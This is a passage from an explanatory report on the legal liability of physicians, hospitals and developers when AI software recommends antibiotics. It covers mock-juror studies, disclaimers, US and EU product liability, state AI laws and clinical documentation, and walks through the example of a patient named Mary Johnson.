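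The patient must also show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 30% of similar patients need intensive care on the right drug and 50% on the wrong one. Of 100 patients given the wrong drug, 50 would need intensive care, but 30 of those would have needed it anyway. The drug therefore accounts for 20 of the 50 cases, or 40%. On those figures alone the claim would fail, even though the wrong drug does harm. The patient would need evidence that the drug more than doubled her risk, or evidence specific to her own case. Some US states relax this rule and compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

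### Four cases

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through what happens when a physician follows or rejects advice that turns out to be right or wrong. They also distinguished advice to give standard care from advice to depart from it, and this matters most in law. A physician who gives standard care is usually safe whatever the software recommended. For Mary Johnson, the main possibilities are:

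| Case | How she could come to harm | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | She has a simple bladder infection and good kidneys, takes nitrofurantoin, and has a rare lung reaction | Probably nobody, unless the physician ignored early symptoms or failed to warn her of a risk she should have known about |
| Correct advice rejected | Her physician orders meropenem and vancomycin for the same infection, and she gets *C. difficile* | The physician, and the hospital if it employs her |
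| Wrong advice followed | She has a kidney infection, takes nitrofurantoin, and develops sepsis | The physician, then possibly the hospital, the laboratory or the developer |
| Wrong advice rejected | Her physician recognises the kidney infection but orders single-dose fosfomycin, which does not suit it either | The physician |

A physician who rejected correct advice could defend herself by showing that other competent physicians would also have chosen the broader drugs. That would be hard to show if the patient was well apart from a simple infection, and easier if she had a fever. The developer would be hard to hold liable because its advice was right, though the patient's lawyer might argue that a complexity score of 5 had misled the physician.

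If a physician follows wrong advice, "the software recommended it" is a weak defence when a competent physician would have caught the error with an ordinary check, such as asking about fever and flank pain. Her defence is much stronger if she could not have detected the error, for example because the laboratory had mixed up two samples. The laboratory would then be the more natural defendant.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the physician as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software without checking it. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective product that the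 treating physician had selected. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the product.

If the physician rejects wrong advice and chooses a suitable drug, there is usually no injury and no claim. If she makes a different mistake, the developer will probably still not be liable, because its advice did not lead to the treatment.

Liability is harder to determine when the software recommends something unusual. Price and colleagues expected a physician who followed such advice and harmed the patient to be liable under current law. But in a passage quoted by HealthExec, they also predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence long before they punished physicians for rejecting its advice.

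With antibiotics, the parties may disagree about which treatment is standard. If Mary Johnson's creatinine clearance were 29 mL/min and nitrofurantoin damaged her nerves, her lawyer could cite the US label and the Beers Criteria. The physician's lawyer could cite British practice, which is more lenient in such cases.

### How mock jurors judge the physician

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would reason in the same way. In March 2020, US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a dose five times as high. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that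 decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the views of physicians matter more there. The mean ratings were:

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
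|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard care, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Standard care, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard care, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

*The article prints 60.07, but its confidence intervals imply 6.07.

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised the physician's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whether the care was standard or nonstandard, while giving standard care raised it by only 0.68. Potential jurors therefore cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI than whether she had followed normal practice, contrary to what Price and colleagues' reading of the law would predict. By 2023, the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 among US adults. In all three later samples, participants rated rejecting standard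 advice as significantly less reasonable than accepting it, but they rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally.

Jury verdicts could differ from these ratings because participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. A judge could also dismiss a case before it reached a jury if the physician had clearly given standard care. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks. This left 401 people in one group and 284 in another, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable, although the results held when the researchers included everyone.

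Neither experiment had a version without AI, but a study of radiologists described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) did. More than 1,300 people judged two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Information about the AI's error rates made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

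The same team later found that a radiologist's workflow affects how mock jurors judge a missed finding. In the study, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had missed the bleed.

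Antibiotic cases might turn out differently. A brain bleed is either on the scan or not, so jurors knew that the AI had been right. Experts may still disagree about the best antibiotic after the patient has been harmed, which would make it easier for a physician who rejected the advice to defend her decision.

### How liability can push a physician towards the first choice

A physician's legal risk from a treatment is the probability that it harms the patient multiplied by the probability that a court then holds the physician liable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the recommended drug would harm 4% of similar patients and the drug the physician prefers would harm 3%. Suppose also that when a patient is harmed, the physician is held liable 10% of the time if she followed the software and 20% if she rejected it. Her legal risk is then 0.4% with the recommended drug and 0.6% with her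 own choice, even though her choice is safer for the patient. At these liability rates, overriding the advice would reduce her legal risk only if it cut the risk of harm by more than half.

This pressure is probably strongest when a report shows only one regimen, because choosing any other drug counts as rejecting the advice. Mary Johnson's report also listed fosfomycin, so her physician could point that out after choosing it. A lawyer could still ask why the physician had passed over the first choice. No experiment has tested how jurors would react to a ranked list.

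Liability can also lead physicians to disregard useful advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". A physician who uses it this way accepts advice that matches her plan and ignores the rest, including advice that would have corrected her. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them and have reason to avoid it in uncertain cases, where a disagreement could later count against them. Physicians can't avoid the AI in this way when an antibiotic report arrives with the laboratory result, because the recommendation is on file whether or not they wanted it.

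Fear of liability encourages physicians to prescribe broad antibiotics, because a patient whose first drug was too narrow can sue, while nobody can sue over a resistant infection that today's prescriptions cause in a stranger ten years later. This fear may lead a physician to override a report that correctly recommends a narrow drug.

In the longer run, the standard of care may change. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that existing malpractice law will require machine-learning diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than physicians' diagnosis, and that this could lead to over-reliance. The respectable-minority rule should slow this change, since it protects physicians who keep to older practice. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both dosage experiments, told Relias Media that physicians who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice,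 because doing so could prevent harm.

### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A line such as "physician judgement required" helps the developer argue that its software only supports a decision the physician makes. For drugs and devices, US courts often accept a warning to the physician as sufficient because she chooses the treatment. The developer and the clinic can also agree by contract which of them will pay for a claim.

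The patient has not signed that contract, so it generally does not bind her. A general disclaimer such as "Use clinical judgement" also does not replace a specific warning, for example that the software never received a kidney result. It does not lower the standard of care for the physician either, because she had to use her judgement anyway. As with other rules on human oversight, the disclaimer may mainly shift blame onto the physician.

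Promising that a human will decide can also lead to legal claims. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes a lawsuit against a large Medicare insurer that used an algorithm in deciding what to cover. A federal court let contract claims proceed because the policy had promised that clinical staff would make those decisions. The court later ordered broad disclosure about the algorithm. The case concerned insurance rather than treatment, but a patient's lawyer could ask similar questions about a label such as "Expert reviewed" if no expert had seen the patient's case.

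Some developers accept more responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, for example, carries malpractice insurance for its system that detects diabetic eye disease and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. A clinic could ask an antibiotic software company for the same terms.

### Suing the developer in the US and the EU

Under strict product liability, a patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Most US courts have hesitated to apply this rule to healthcare software, which they have tended to treat as a service that advises a physician. The physician's final decision therefore also protects the developer.

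FDA review can also block some claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred claims about the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a device that FDA had cleared as equivalent to an existing one. The Court has not ruled on FDA's route for new kinds of device, which Sepsis ImmunoScore took. A developer that keeps its software outside device law gives up this possible defence.

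The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it differs from US practice in ways that matter for antibiotic advice:

- The developer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.
- The developer remains fully liable to the patient even if the physician's mistake contributed to the injury.
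- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

A court must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If busy physicians predictably accept the first regimen on a page, a warning to check everything may not make the software safe enough. The patient still has to show that the advice was defective, and one wrong recommendation does not prove that. National law still governs claims against the physician. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

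### Duties for US clinicians who use AI

Several states have added duties that apply even if nobody is harmed. According to Chambers, a Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 requires providers to disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment. Since September 2025, another Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. It is unclear whether a library of expert-approved regimens would count as AI under these laws, but telling the patient about it takes little effort.

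Other state laws are less relevant to antibiotic reports. A California law bars AI tools from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, and an Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy independently. Colorado replaced its broad AI act in 2026 with a narrower law on disclosure, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal executive order of December 2025 opposes state AI laws, but they remain enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them.

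Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, *45 CFR 92.210*, these programmes must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. OneChoice can use age and sex, so a clinic that receives federal money would need to consider it under this rule. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule also covers tools that are not software, such as flowcharts, so it would probably cover the creatinine clearance formula, which uses age and sex. The rule does not forbid such inputs, and ignoring an 82-year-old's age when choosing a dose would make care worse.

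Enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology reported that providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but that staff changes and shifting priorities at the health department had made the department's intentions unclear. A court vacated parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but a Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, apparently including the provision on decision-support tools.

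### What the physician's note should record

A good note lets an outsider see why the treatment was reasonable at the time. Suppose Mary Johnson has a creatinine clearance of 29 mL/min and her physician chooses fosfomycin. The note could record:

- **Her symptoms and the diagnosis:** two days of burning and urgency, no fever or flank pain, probable simple bladder infection.
- **The facts that affect the drug:** no known allergies, current medicines checked, clearance 29 mL/min with the date of the creatinine result.
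- **The software's advice:** nitrofurantoin first, with a copy of the report as it appeared that day.
- **The decision and the reason:** fosfomycin 3 g once, because of her kidney function.
- **The plan:** culture sent, a call in two days, and instructions to return sooner if she develops a fever.

The physician's reasons for accepting the recommendation deserve as much space in the record as her reasons for rejecting it. A stock sentence saying that she "exercised independent judgement" adds little, especially if the computer logged that she had the report open for four seconds. Entering the symptoms and diagnosis before opening the report might also help her in court, as reading the scan first helped the radiologist.

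An honest note can also hurt the physician. If she recorded a creatinine clearance of 29 and prescribed nitrofurantoin without giving a reason, the note would show that she knew about the risk. Leaving the number out would not help her much, because the laboratory also has a record of it.
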